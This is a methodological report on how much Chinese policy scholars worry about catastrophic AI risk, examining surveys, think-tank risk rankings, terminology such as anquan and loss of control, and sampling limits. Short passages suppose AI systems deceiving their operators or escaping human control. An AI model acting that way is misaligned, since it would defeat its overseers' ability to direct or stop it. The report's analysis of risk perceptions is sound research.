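# What Chinese Policy Scholars Think About Catastrophic AI Risk: The Evidence and Its Limits

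## Who are China's policy scholars, and what would count as knowing the spread of their views?

Chinese universities, state academies and government think tanks employ many lawyers, political scientists, international relations specialists and security analysts who study how artificial intelligence should be governed. Some of them have warned in print that AI could cause a catastrophe. It is harder to find out how many of their colleagues agree, though analysts in China and abroad have tried to do so through surveys, readings of journals and media, translation projects and counts of signatures.

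Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society. Existential risk, the most severe kind, is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would survive it.

In this report, a policy scholar is an academic or think-tank researcher in governance, law, international relations or security. An AI scientist builds or studies AI systems technically, even if they also advise government. The distinction matters because some of the most prominent Chinese warnings come from AI scientists. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI able to improve itself would cause catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI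 Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, treats the paper as an early sign of concern among top scientists, partly because Gao had led the Communist Party's Politburo in a study session on AI. The paper is good evidence of Gao's views and some evidence of his fellow scientists' views, but it doesn't show what legal scholars think.

### The people and their institutions

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the natural place to start. Its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) dates from April 2020. I-AIIG lists Xue Lan, a science policy specialist, as its head and Andrew Yao, an AI scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as chair of its academic committee. Tsinghua also houses the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), led by former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, which has long held talks on AI and security with American think tanks.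 A vice dean on I-AIIG's staff list is also deputy director of CISS, so an analyst who samples both institutes may count the same person twice.

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai produced *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), which reviewed developments for that year's World AI Conference. It also produced *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), in which two research assistants summarised the latest international assessment of AI risks for Chinese readers. Peking University has schools of law and international studies, but the person Sheehan singles out there is Gao, a dean and AI scientist.

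Legal scholars have been unusually active. Zhou Hui of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law each led the drafting of an unofficial "model" AI law. Law scholars at Nanjing University released a third in April 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that both tracks and promotes AI safety work in China, publishes the newsletter.

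Two state think tanks complete the usual list. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) works under the industry ministry, and its staff write standards and policy papers and test models. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) specialises in national security. Policy scholars also work outside Beijing and Shanghai. AI Safety in China covered a long journal essay on AI and biosafety by Xiao Xi, dean of the school of international and public affairs at Jilin University in the north-east, and there must be many other deans and lecturers whose work no newsletter has covered.

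### How scholars advise, and why outsiders read them

Technology executives often dominate AI policy debates in the United States. Sheehan writes that Chinese executives are less eager and less able to do so, and that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies instead. One of these academics, Xue Lan, is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, according to *Lan Xue*, a profile in the journal Risk Sciences. In 2021 an advisory committee he chaired issued ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Two years later Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that contained nearly the same words. The similarity doesn't prove that the wording came from the committee, but it explains why people read what such committees write.

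Carnegie Endowment (2023) described policymaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events create a need for policy. Xi's priorities and party ideology determine what counts as a problem. Scholars, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists then argue over solutions in a "world of ideas". Finally, the ministries draft the rule. Proposals move back and forth between the layers.

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) followed one provision back through this funnel. Chinese labour sociologists had studied couriers whose routes and delivery times were set by an algorithm. In 2020, a magazine article that built on their work went viral and caused a public outcry. The regulation on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm.

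Cases like this persuaded foreign analysts to move "further up the policy supply chain", in the words of an overview from the think tank CIRSD, and read what professors write before the regulation appears. Arcesati and Creemers take the same approach in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, commenting on translated scholarly and official texts as a glimpse of the policy debate. This method suits its purpose of forecasting policy, but it also steers readers towards people with influence. Someone who wants to know what Beijing will do next is right to read Xue Lan and skip the lecturer in a provincial law school, but will learn very little about what such lecturers think. All of these people also write within political limits that affect what they publish.

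Since February 2025, policy scholars and AI scientists have had a formal meeting place in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched alongside the Paris AI Action Summit as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes but, unlike them, is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Xue Lan represents the policy side, with Fu Ying as the network's public champion. Yao represents the scientific side with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who works on both brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) records her telling a Paris audience that the network had government support. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the state planning commission had confirmed this by October 2025, but that the association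 still had no staff or budget of its own.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, concluded that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. They judged that its leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risk and hold a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Calling the position a minority one is a claim about how views are spread. The judgement rests on dozens of interviews and hundreds of documents, which are a respectable basis for it but don't show what share of people in Chinese AI policy hold the position.

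### Anquan and loss of control

The word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, complicates any count of Chinese statements about AI safety. An engineer who fears that a model will deceive its operators and an official who fears that a chatbot will discuss forbidden politics both work on AI *anquan*. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI makes the usual distinction between safety, which is protection against broadly harmful consequences such as accidents and misuse, and security, which is the protection of AI systems from attack. It uses "safety/security" where the Chinese could mean either, as does the translator Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

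Sometimes only the surrounding text indicates which dangers *anquan* refers to. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* without specifying the dangers. Sheehan inferred that it meant large-scale threats to the public, because the neighbouring clauses dealt with disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content appeared in a different section. The official explainer then covered employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, so his inference only partly settles the meaning. After the World AI Conference of July 2026, the analyst Paul Triolo wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that *anquan* had more often meant public safety and social stability than loss of control or weapons risks, but that this was beginning to change.

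The Chinese term for "loss of control" (失控) covers more than the English phrase suggests. In its strong sense, it means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding guide that experts from government-linked institutes, universities and companies helped to write. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer 2025) quotes a passage from it on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That passage is about losing control of information, which a terrorist might get from a chatbot. The framework also covers the strong sense and proposes circuit breakers as a remedy. In his commentary, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, classed both as "existential risks", although most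 attacks with such weapons would not wipe out humanity.

Xue Lan's usage raises a similar doubt. In an interview with the newsletter Pekingnology, he sorted AI risks into three kinds, called losing control the most concerning, and said it had already begun to emerge. He may have meant early warning signs of something much worse, or just as easily the ordinary misbehaviour of present systems. Counting uses of the phrase would not distinguish between these meanings.

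### A five-step scale

The scale below sorts scholars by how much weight they give to catastrophic risk, because "concerned about AI risk" is too coarse a label for people who use these words.

| Step | What the scholar holds |
|---|---|
| 1. Rejects | The risk is not real; talk of it is science fiction or a distraction. |
| 2. Remote | It is possible in principle, but too distant or unlikely to call for more than watching. |
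| 3. Listed | It is one risk among many, with no special claim on attention. |
| 4. Serious but subordinate | It is grave and needs action, but gives way to development or national security when they conflict. |
| 5. Priority | It should shape policy now, even at some cost to development or national security. |

A scholar who only endorsed Framework 2.0, which covers nearly thirty risks, would fall under "listed". The typical expression of the "serious but subordinate" view is a party saying that Sheehan often hears from scholars and advisers: failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

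Real texts are harder to place on the scale. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, as extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gave this risk medium-to-low priority and recommended long-term monitoring. "Remote" seems the best fit. The scale is based on what a writer wants done, so someone who thought the danger equally unlikely but wanted heavy spending to counter it today would be placed at "priority".

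CAICT's report also "acknowledges the risk", but that phrase can cover very different views. In an invented example, a scholar writes, "While seizing the opportunities of AI, we must also attend to risks such as loss of control." The scholar may think the danger is a century away and mention it for completeness ("remote"), may be including it as one item in a long list ("listed"), or may think it is grave but that opportunity comes first ("serious but subordinate"). Taken at face value, the sentence rules out only the two ends of the scale. A coder could correctly file it under "acknowledges the risk", but that category would then group someone who would do nothing this decade with someone who would regulate now if growth allowed it.

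### Denominators, samples and selection

Even if every scholar could be placed on the scale, an analyst would still have to decide which scholars to place. The population is the whole group the analyst wants to know about, and its size is the denominator when calculating the share who hold a view. The sample is the people the analyst actually asks or reads. Selection is whatever determined who got into the sample.

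Any estimate of how many scholars worry about catastrophic risk depends heavily on how the sample was chosen. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose China has 2,000 policy scholars who write about AI, and an analyst reads 100 of them and finds that 40 treat catastrophic risk as serious or as a priority. If the analyst picked the 100 at random, the share among all 2,000 is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. But if the analyst picked them because they had spoken at AI safety conferences, nothing is known about the other 1,900, and the true share could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if none of them share the worry, to 97 per cent, if all of them do. Reading another 100 conference speakers would hardly narrow that range.

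A list of worried scholars is weaker evidence than this, because it leaves out those who aren't worried. A list of forty names shows that at least forty people worry, which refutes the claim that nobody in China does, but it doesn't show what fraction of scholars worry. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a list of this kind, published by an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. As its title indicates, it selects for promising signals, and its entries include Xi Jinping and a Chinese ambassador to the United Nations, neither of whom is a scholar.

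Selection also affects careful observers who are not compiling other people's views. Triolo left the 2026 Shanghai conference convinced that China's "fast-growing safety community" should now be taken seriously. Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference and reported, in the same collection by Graylin and colleagues, that loss of control was largely absent from AI laboratories' priorities and that proposals built around it were unlikely to gain traction. Both may well be right about the people they met, since Triolo's account centres on the institutes that evaluate AI systems, while Graylin's draws on developers and on contacts close to the regulators.

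Nobody seems to have published a roster of Chinese policy scholars. Anyone compiling one would have to decide whether to include Fudan's research assistants, a retired diplomat like Fu Ying, or the ministry staff who co-write CAICT's reports. They would also have to choose between listing everyone in the relevant disciplines and listing only those who write about AI, who may have taken up the subject because it worried them. An analyst would know the spread of views if they surveyed a random sample from the roster, got most of them to reply, and asked a question that distinguishes between the five steps, in conditions private enough for candid answers.

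## What have surveys asked Chinese scholars, and what did they answer?

No published survey appears to have asked China's policy scholars, as a group, how likely or urgent they think an AI catastrophe is. The closest substitutes are two online questionnaires from 2021 and 2023, whose respondents included some humanities and social science scholars as well as AI researchers, engineers and people in other jobs. Zeng Yi led both for the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), which he founded in Beijing.

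### The 2021 survey on strong AI

The first survey, described in Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Anyone could answer its 13 questions on a phone or computer. The team posted the survey publicly and shared it on the messaging app WeChat, through friend groups and personal feeds. Respondents were anonymous and could skip questions. The team collected 1,049 forms and discarded 17 as invalid, leaving 1,032.

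Zeng and Sun give the share of respondents from each field. Multiplying by 1,032 turns the shares into people.

| Field | Share of respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI scholars | 14.15% | 146 |
| AI research and development in industry and elsewhere | 14.73% | 152 |
| Other natural sciences | 27.33% | 282 |
| Scholars in the humanities and social sciences | 5.33% | 55 |
| Other professions | 38.47% | 397 |

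In the survey, "strong AI" covered both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which surpasses people in every respect. Of all respondents, 68.41 per cent said that strong AI poses an existential risk to humanity, and 77.13 per cent said that it should be developed.

The respondents included 63 experts with fellowships or similar honours, whom the team had invited through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and three professional societies for AI, computing and automation. In this group, 72.13 per cent saw an existential risk, but that is limited evidence of what China's leading experts think. The figure corresponds to 44 of the 61 who answered the question, and if two of those 44 had said no, the group's share would have matched everyone else's. The organisations that invited them are also technical, so the figure describes eminent AI scientists and engineers and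 has little bearing on the views of eminent lawyers.

Humanities and social science scholars are the only group in the table likely to contain many policy scholars. Of these, 63.64 per cent wanted strong AI to be developed, the lowest share in any field. Zeng and Sun took this as a sign that these scholars worry more than others about ethics and safety. But the group had only 55 people, of whom 35 said yes. About 42 would have said yes if the group had matched the overall figure, so the finding depends on the answers of about seven people.

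Even if the team had drawn those 55 at random from all such scholars in China, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The usual formula is 1.96 times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share who said yes (0.6364) and *n* is the number of people who answered (55). The true share could then plausibly lie anywhere from 51 per cent, about an even split, to 76 per cent, almost as high as everyone else's.

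The formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and this sample was not random. The 55 respondents were people who came across the form, perhaps often through an AI ethics centre's contacts, and cared enough about strong AI to complete it. They may have been more worried or more excited than their colleagues, but the results don't show which.

The label "humanities and social sciences" is also a poor fit for policy scholars, because it covers philosophers, historians and economists along with lawyers and security analysts, and Zeng and Sun did not separate them. The only finding on existential risk in their text is that belief in it was more common outside the AI fields than inside them.

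### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

Most of the 2021 respondents who saw strong AI as an existential risk still wanted it developed. The percentages correspond to 706 respondents who saw an existential risk and 796 who wanted strong AI developed. Since there were only 1,032 respondents, at least 470 of them, about two-thirds of those who saw the risk, must have given both answers (706 + 796 − 1,032 = 470).

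Another pair of answers helps explain this. About 69 per cent said that strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans, and by the same arithmetic, more than half of those who saw an existential risk must have agreed. These respondents probably took "poses an existential risk" to mean that the danger is real but people may be able to manage it. They can hardly have meant that AI will probably wipe us out.

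A person can consistently believe that a technology might end humanity, that it probably won't, and that it is worth having, especially if they think the danger is a long way off. Most respondents did not expect strong AI within ten years. The date they chose most often was 2050, followed by "after 2120". They also saw large benefits. In reply to an open question, they mentioned higher productivity, machines that take over dangerous work and the exploration of unknown fields.

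The published results include an estimate of when strong AI will arrive but nothing on how likely the catastrophe is, when it might happen or how it ranks against other problems. Two hypothetical scholars could both answer yes while holding very different views. One puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, some time after 2120, and thinks unemployment matters far more, which belongs at "remote" on the five-step scale. The other puts it at one in five by 2040 and wants new laws this year, which belongs at "priority". The bottom of the scale is also unclear, because a scholar who thinks the chance is one in a million might reasonably answer yes or no.

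It is also not certain how respondents understood the question. Zeng and Sun list definitions for six terms, from "specialized artificial intelligence" to "strong AI", but not for "existential risk". When respondents described the risks of strong AI in their own words, they most often mentioned problems that would arise because it was uncontrollable, and some wrote of machines destroying or enslaving humanity. Most also worried about unemployment, inequality or unfairness, so some who said yes to an existential risk may have been thinking of social upheaval. And because "strong AI" covered both human-level AI and superintelligence, scholars who feared only superintelligence could not express that with a yes or a no.

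Pollsters outside China have asked for more detail. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey of experts and American voters. Respondents rated the likelihood of 18 risks from advanced AI on a slider from 0 to 100 per cent, and the impact of each on a scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so they could say that an outcome would be terrible but was very unlikely. They also answered two questions about who should manage the risks and what those in charge should do. Critics argue that asking for probabilities can tilt a survey towards alarm.

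Surveys can also ask whether a risk is acceptable, and the answer includes a judgement about policy that a bare yes does not. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, polled 111 people in US national security between April and July 2026, including former under secretaries and retired generals. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that over half said the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was already at or above the level they considered acceptable. Chinese respondents could have answered the same question, but nobody seems to have asked them.

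To distinguish "serious but subordinate" from "priority", a Chinese survey would need a question that makes respondents weigh safety against another goal. For instance, it could ask whether China should require safety tests that would delay its best models by six months, even if the United States required no such tests.

### The 2023 survey on a pause

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. By 4 April, 566 people across China had answered an anonymous online questionnaire about the letter, run by CLAI and a centre that Zeng directs at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reports the results.

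| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the pause the letter called for | 27.39% | 155 |
| Supports a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Does not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Does not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not explained in the text | 6.88% | 39 |

The researchers summed this up as roughly 30 per cent for, 30 per cent against and 30 per cent who thought a pause would achieve nothing. But wanting a pause and expecting it to work are separate matters, and respondents had to choose between them. The third group could therefore include both people who wanted a pause but were sure that no laboratory would observe it and people who thought the idea was silly. Support in principle was about 63 per cent if everyone in that group would have welcomed a pause that worked, and 33 per cent if none of them would have. Opposition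 could likewise have been anywhere from 31 to 60 per cent.

Asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model "used in social services", 90.81 per cent of respondents said yes, as did 82.66 per cent of those who rejected the pause. Opposition to a pause should therefore not be treated as a lack of concern. But the question named no specific rule, cost or danger, and it was about models in use, whereas the letter was about models in training. Respondents could have been thinking of fraud, bad medical advice or forbidden political content. Anyone in favour of *anquan* in any of its senses could say yes, so the 90.81 per cent is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

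Asked how continued work on large models would affect society, 86.04 per cent of respondents expected a very or somewhat positive effect. Because only 13.96 per cent did not, more than half of those who supported a pause must also have expected a positive effect.

Views varied by field. People who worked on large models were the most likely to reject the pause, at 45.71 per cent, though 81.43 per cent of them backed mandatory frameworks. Respondents in the humanities and social sciences, psychology, and medicine were more supportive of a pause than those in AI and computer science, and more worried about the effects of large models on society. Humanities and social science scholars had also been the most hesitant group in a survey two years earlier. This slightly strengthens the finding, but the two surveys aren't independent, since the same team ran both online and may have reached some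 of the same people.

The groups were small here too. The two percentages for people working on large models are consistent with a group of 70. Every respondent from psychology and cognitive science supported mandatory frameworks, but there may have been only 17 of them, since another figure for that field, 23.52 per cent, is almost exactly four out of 17. The text doesn't give the number of respondents from the humanities and social sciences. It also describes them as practitioners and professionals, a wider group than the scholars counted in 2021.

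Zeng publicly supports caution about AI. MIRI lists him as a signatory of the pause letter his survey asked about, and he argued for caution again in an interview for China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). His advocacy is a good reason to ask whose friends and followers received the surveys, but a weaker reason to distrust the reported numbers, because an advocate of caution would be unlikely to invent them. More than three-quarters of his 2021 respondents wanted strong AI developed, and only a third of his 2023 respondents backed a pause.

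Both surveys are too old to show what the same people think at the end of 2026. Zeng and Sun point out that few people in China were discussing artificial general intelligence in mid-2021, compared with when they released their report. The 2023 respondents were reacting to a letter less than a week old.

### Security experts' annual risk lists

Later Chinese polls on AI risk have mostly surveyed people other than policy scholars. For example, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University. The closest thing to a poll of policy scholars is an annual expert consultation on the dangers facing China, run by CISS, the Tsinghua security centre that Fu Ying founded.

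The centre's *External Security Risks for China in 2025* (2025) drew on more than 40 experts in international relations, as well as officials and companies, and ranked eight risks. "The escalation of AI security threats" came sixth, one place below tensions in the South China Sea. *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) combined a questionnaire with in-depth interviews of "dozens of senior experts". It ranked ten risks, taking account of their probability, severity, controllability and links with other risks. AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure came eighth, below several disputes with the United States, Japan, the Philippines and Europe.

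These are the right sort of respondents, and the reports give some idea of the AI dangers they had in mind. CISS's 2025 list included an arms race in military AI, faulty early-warning systems that might accidentally escalate a conflict, disinformation, and attacks on payment systems. According to the list, self-learning weapons also make it harder to control what triggers an attack, which is a narrow, military version of losing control. The 2026 list included attacks on power grids and stock exchanges that could halt economic activity for days or weeks.

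In its 2026 report, CISS wrote that AI systems might come close to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, within the year. Five years earlier, most of CLAI's respondents had doubted that strong AI would arrive within a decade. Wen Gao's 2021 warning of catastrophe centred on self-improving AI, but the CISS report discusses self-improvement only as a reason to expect stronger cyberattacks. It doesn't mention extinction or AI systems escaping human control.

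This ranking does not show that the experts reject those dangers. CISS was compiling external threats to China over the coming year. An AI system that escaped its operators' control in a Hangzhou laboratory would not be external, and a catastrophe in 2035 would fall outside the period. The reports also give only the final order, without the questionnaire, the number of replies or the scores behind each rank, so AI may have come eighth because almost everyone considered it middling, or because a few experts put it at the top and the rest ignored it.

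The drop from sixth place to eighth also means little, because the entry changed from AI threats in general in 2025 to cyberattacks in 2026, and the 2026 list was longer.

International expert polls do not fill the gap. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that drew 362 responses from foreign policy experts. Of the 232 who gave details about themselves, 84 per cent were based in North America and 3 per cent, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes Japan, South Korea and Australia as well as China. A better poll of Chinese policy scholars may exist in a Chinese-language journal or an internal government study, but if so it has not circulated widely.

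### How pollsters have reached China's international relations scholars

Researchers have polled a large part of this population on other subjects. Huiyun Feng and Kai He, political scientists who work outside China, began surveying Chinese international relations scholars in 2012 at the annual conference of the Chinese Community of Political Science and International Studies in Beijing. They reported that almost half of that year's respondents thought the United States would remain the global hegemon for the next ten years. That figure is rough, but it describes a defined group, and no comparable figure exists for Chinese policy scholars' views on catastrophic AI risk.

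Feng and He ran the second round in July 2013 with help from an institute at Tsinghua, as they explain in *Examining China’s Assertiveness through the Eyes of Chinese IR Scholars* (2014). They handed out a questionnaire at the conference registration table, and conference staff helped collect it. It had 38 questions on policy and six on the respondents. Feng and He left out general questions, such as whether people liked the United States, and asked about matters that require professional knowledge, such as the American "rebalancing" towards Asia. The conference normally draws about 800 people, and 360 completed the form, a response rate of around 45 per cent.

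The sample had clear weaknesses. Half of the respondents were students, and 59 per cent were between 21 and 30 years old. University faculty made up 26.1 per cent and researchers 8.3 per cent, or about 124 people together. The rest were journalists and others. Feng and He admit that they could not control who attended and that the sample may not reflect the full range of scholars' views. They call the survey a pilot and attribute the earlier lack of such surveys to the difficulty of drawing a random sample from such a large and varied academic system.

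Even so, 124 is more than twice the number of humanities and social science scholars in CLAI's 2021 survey, and all 124 had come to a conference on politics and international relations. The method can also be repeated. Feng, He and a third political scientist, Xiaojun Li, surveyed the same conference every year from 2014 to 2017. In *How China Sees the World*, they used the more than 1,200 questionnaires from those years, alongside articles in five Chinese journals, to track how opinion changed.

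American pollsters have a list of all the international relations scholars in their country, which Feng and He lacked for China. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project defines an international relations scholar as someone who works in a university's political science department or professional school and teaches or studies issues that cross borders. In March 2022, TRIP contacted 4,598 such scholars in the United States for its *Snap Poll 17*, and 866 answered at least one question. The 19 per cent response rate was less than half that of the Beijing conference. But because TRIP knew whom it had contacted, it could compare those who replied with the whole profession by gender, academic rank and type of university, and it found them roughly similar. Nobody can check the Beijing figures this way, because the 800 people at the conference had selected themselves from a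 population of unknown size.

The list-based approach has spread beyond the United States. In *Future of the International Order Survey (FIOS)*, Milner, Peterson and colleagues (2020) tried to contact every international relations scholar in 17 countries, including Australia and Poland but not China.

Until someone compiles a Chinese list, the obvious way to survey scholars about AI is to borrow the conference method. A general international relations conference would be better than an AI safety meeting, because most attendees have not chosen AI as their subject and so have not selected themselves for worrying about it. Law professors would need a separate poll at their own conference. The survey would have to be more private than a paper form handed back to conference staff, because candid answers matter as much as the number of responses.

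If attendance and response were the same as in 2013, such a poll would reach about 124 faculty members and researchers. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, small enough to distinguish a view held by a fifth of scholars from one held by half.

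## Can surveys of AI researchers and students stand in for policy scholars?

Nobody seems to have polled Chinese policy scholars on AI, so writers who want a number have to take it from a survey of another group. They can choose from a survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers worldwide, an international panel of experts on AI risk, and a poll of students at two Beijing universities.

Surveys of AI researchers or students can stand in for surveys of policy scholars only if the groups think alike or somebody has measured how they differ. Suppose a survey finds that 40 per cent of AI scientists treat catastrophic risk as a priority. The share among policy scholars could be higher or lower by an unknown amount. A random sample of 2,778 AI scientists would estimate the share among AI scientists to within about two percentage points, but even a sample of 20,000 would not measure the difference between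 the two professions.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the third, from October 2023. According to the 2024 preprint, the team emailed every author they could trace from the previous year's papers at five conferences and one journal. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people worried about risk. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) answered. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

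The results also differ by region, which is why people interested in China are tempted to use them. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than the rest. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar difference in a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49 per cent shorter than those with one from North America, which matched the result of AI Impacts' 2016 round.

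The 2019 difference was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues also controlled for the wording of the question. They had asked some respondents how many years it would take for human-level AI to become 10, 50 or 90 per cent likely, and others how likely it was within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first wording produced timelines 57 per cent shorter than the second, a slightly larger effect than that of an Asian degree.

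Expecting AI soon also doesn't imply fearing it. The preprint's appendices give mixed evidence on whether fear of extinction differs by region. When Grace and colleagues asked directly for the probability of extinction, the median was 10 per cent among people with a first degree from Asia and 5 per cent among those from North America and Europe. They also asked everyone to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent in every region. The Asian graduates were more optimistic on this question, with a median of 15 per cent for "extremely good" against 10 per cent among the North American graduates.

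The gap on the direct question may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to give round numbers. If 49 people in a group of 100 answered 5 per cent and 51 answered 10 per cent, the median would be 10 per cent. If two people switched from 10 to 5, the median would drop to 5 per cent.

Using public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, Grace and colleagues estimated that people in Asia were 84 per cent as likely to respond as the average, which would mean a response rate of roughly 13 per cent instead of 15. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, argues that a perfectly balanced sample would therefore have rated AI as riskier, because the under-represented group gave higher extinction figures. But the *FAQ* applies the 84 per cent to people who took their first degree in Asia, whereas the preprint applies it to people in Asia. The distinction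 between these groups matters for learning about China.

### Why a first degree in Asia doesn't mean a job in China

Asia includes India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as well as China, and many of its AI graduates leave. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2025 paper about whether AI could have feelings, reports that 265 of the AI researchers in its sample came from Asia but only 98 lived there. Even if all 98 were originally from Asia, 167 of the 265, or 63 per cent, had moved away.

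Few of the people in these samples live in China. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which draws on the same 2019 survey as Zhang and colleagues, has residence data for 452 of its 524 respondents. Of those 452, 209 lived in the United States and 21 in China.

Grouping researchers by where they earned their first degree places a Tsinghua graduate working at a Californian laboratory under Asia, and a Shanghai professor who was an undergraduate at Berkeley under North America. The graduate in California follows the American debate about extinction and doesn't need to please a Chinese ministry. If researchers in the Asian group do worry more, the difference may come from those who emigrated.

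The survey also misses the AI researchers whose work is closest to policy. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, pointed to the specialist conferences on AI and ethics, which are not among the six venues. Mitchell also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. The preprint supports this, reporting that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average. The AI scientists who advise the Chinese government, such as Wen Gao and Andrew Yao, are very senior, so the survey probably underrepresents people like them. However, citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive.

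### The same profession, a different question

*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), a survey of 4,260 AI researchers conducted in the summer of 2024, seems at first to contradict all this. One open-ended question was "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 of the replies by hand. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named the alignment and control of AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent.

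The two surveys are compatible. The typical AI researcher sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction, and about one in thirty names it as their main worry. A researcher who gives that estimate can still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Any figure used to stand in for the views of Chinese scholars therefore depends on how the survey worded its question.

The London survey reached people in more than 90 countries, and Karanam compares academics with industry researchers but doesn't compare countries, so the Chinese answers can't be separated out. AI Impacts also notes that its response rate was 4 per cent.

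Both surveys are getting old, and opinion in this profession changes quickly. In AI Impacts' 2022 round, respondents thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2023 round, 14 months later, respondents put that year at 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of a fourth round, but that round dates from 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI.

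### The 2026 Delphi study

A Delphi study finds out what a panel of experts can agree on. The panellists answer a questionnaire without learning who else said what. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the group's answers, and the panellists may revise their own. This repeats until the panel meets a rule for consensus or the planned rounds run out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the method to 272 experts from around the world.

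Its panel looks more like policy scholars than AI Impacts' sample does. Universities were the most common employer, and 57 per cent of panellists listed governance failure among their areas of expertise. Anonymity would also be useful in China, because a lecturer could disagree with a dean without being identified.

The panel can't provide a figure for China, though. The study's table of regions covers 211 people, 17 of them in Asia, and doesn't divide Asia into countries. Even if all 17 worked in China and the organisers had picked them at random, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points, so a result of 50 per cent could mean anything from about a quarter to three-quarters of Chinese experts.

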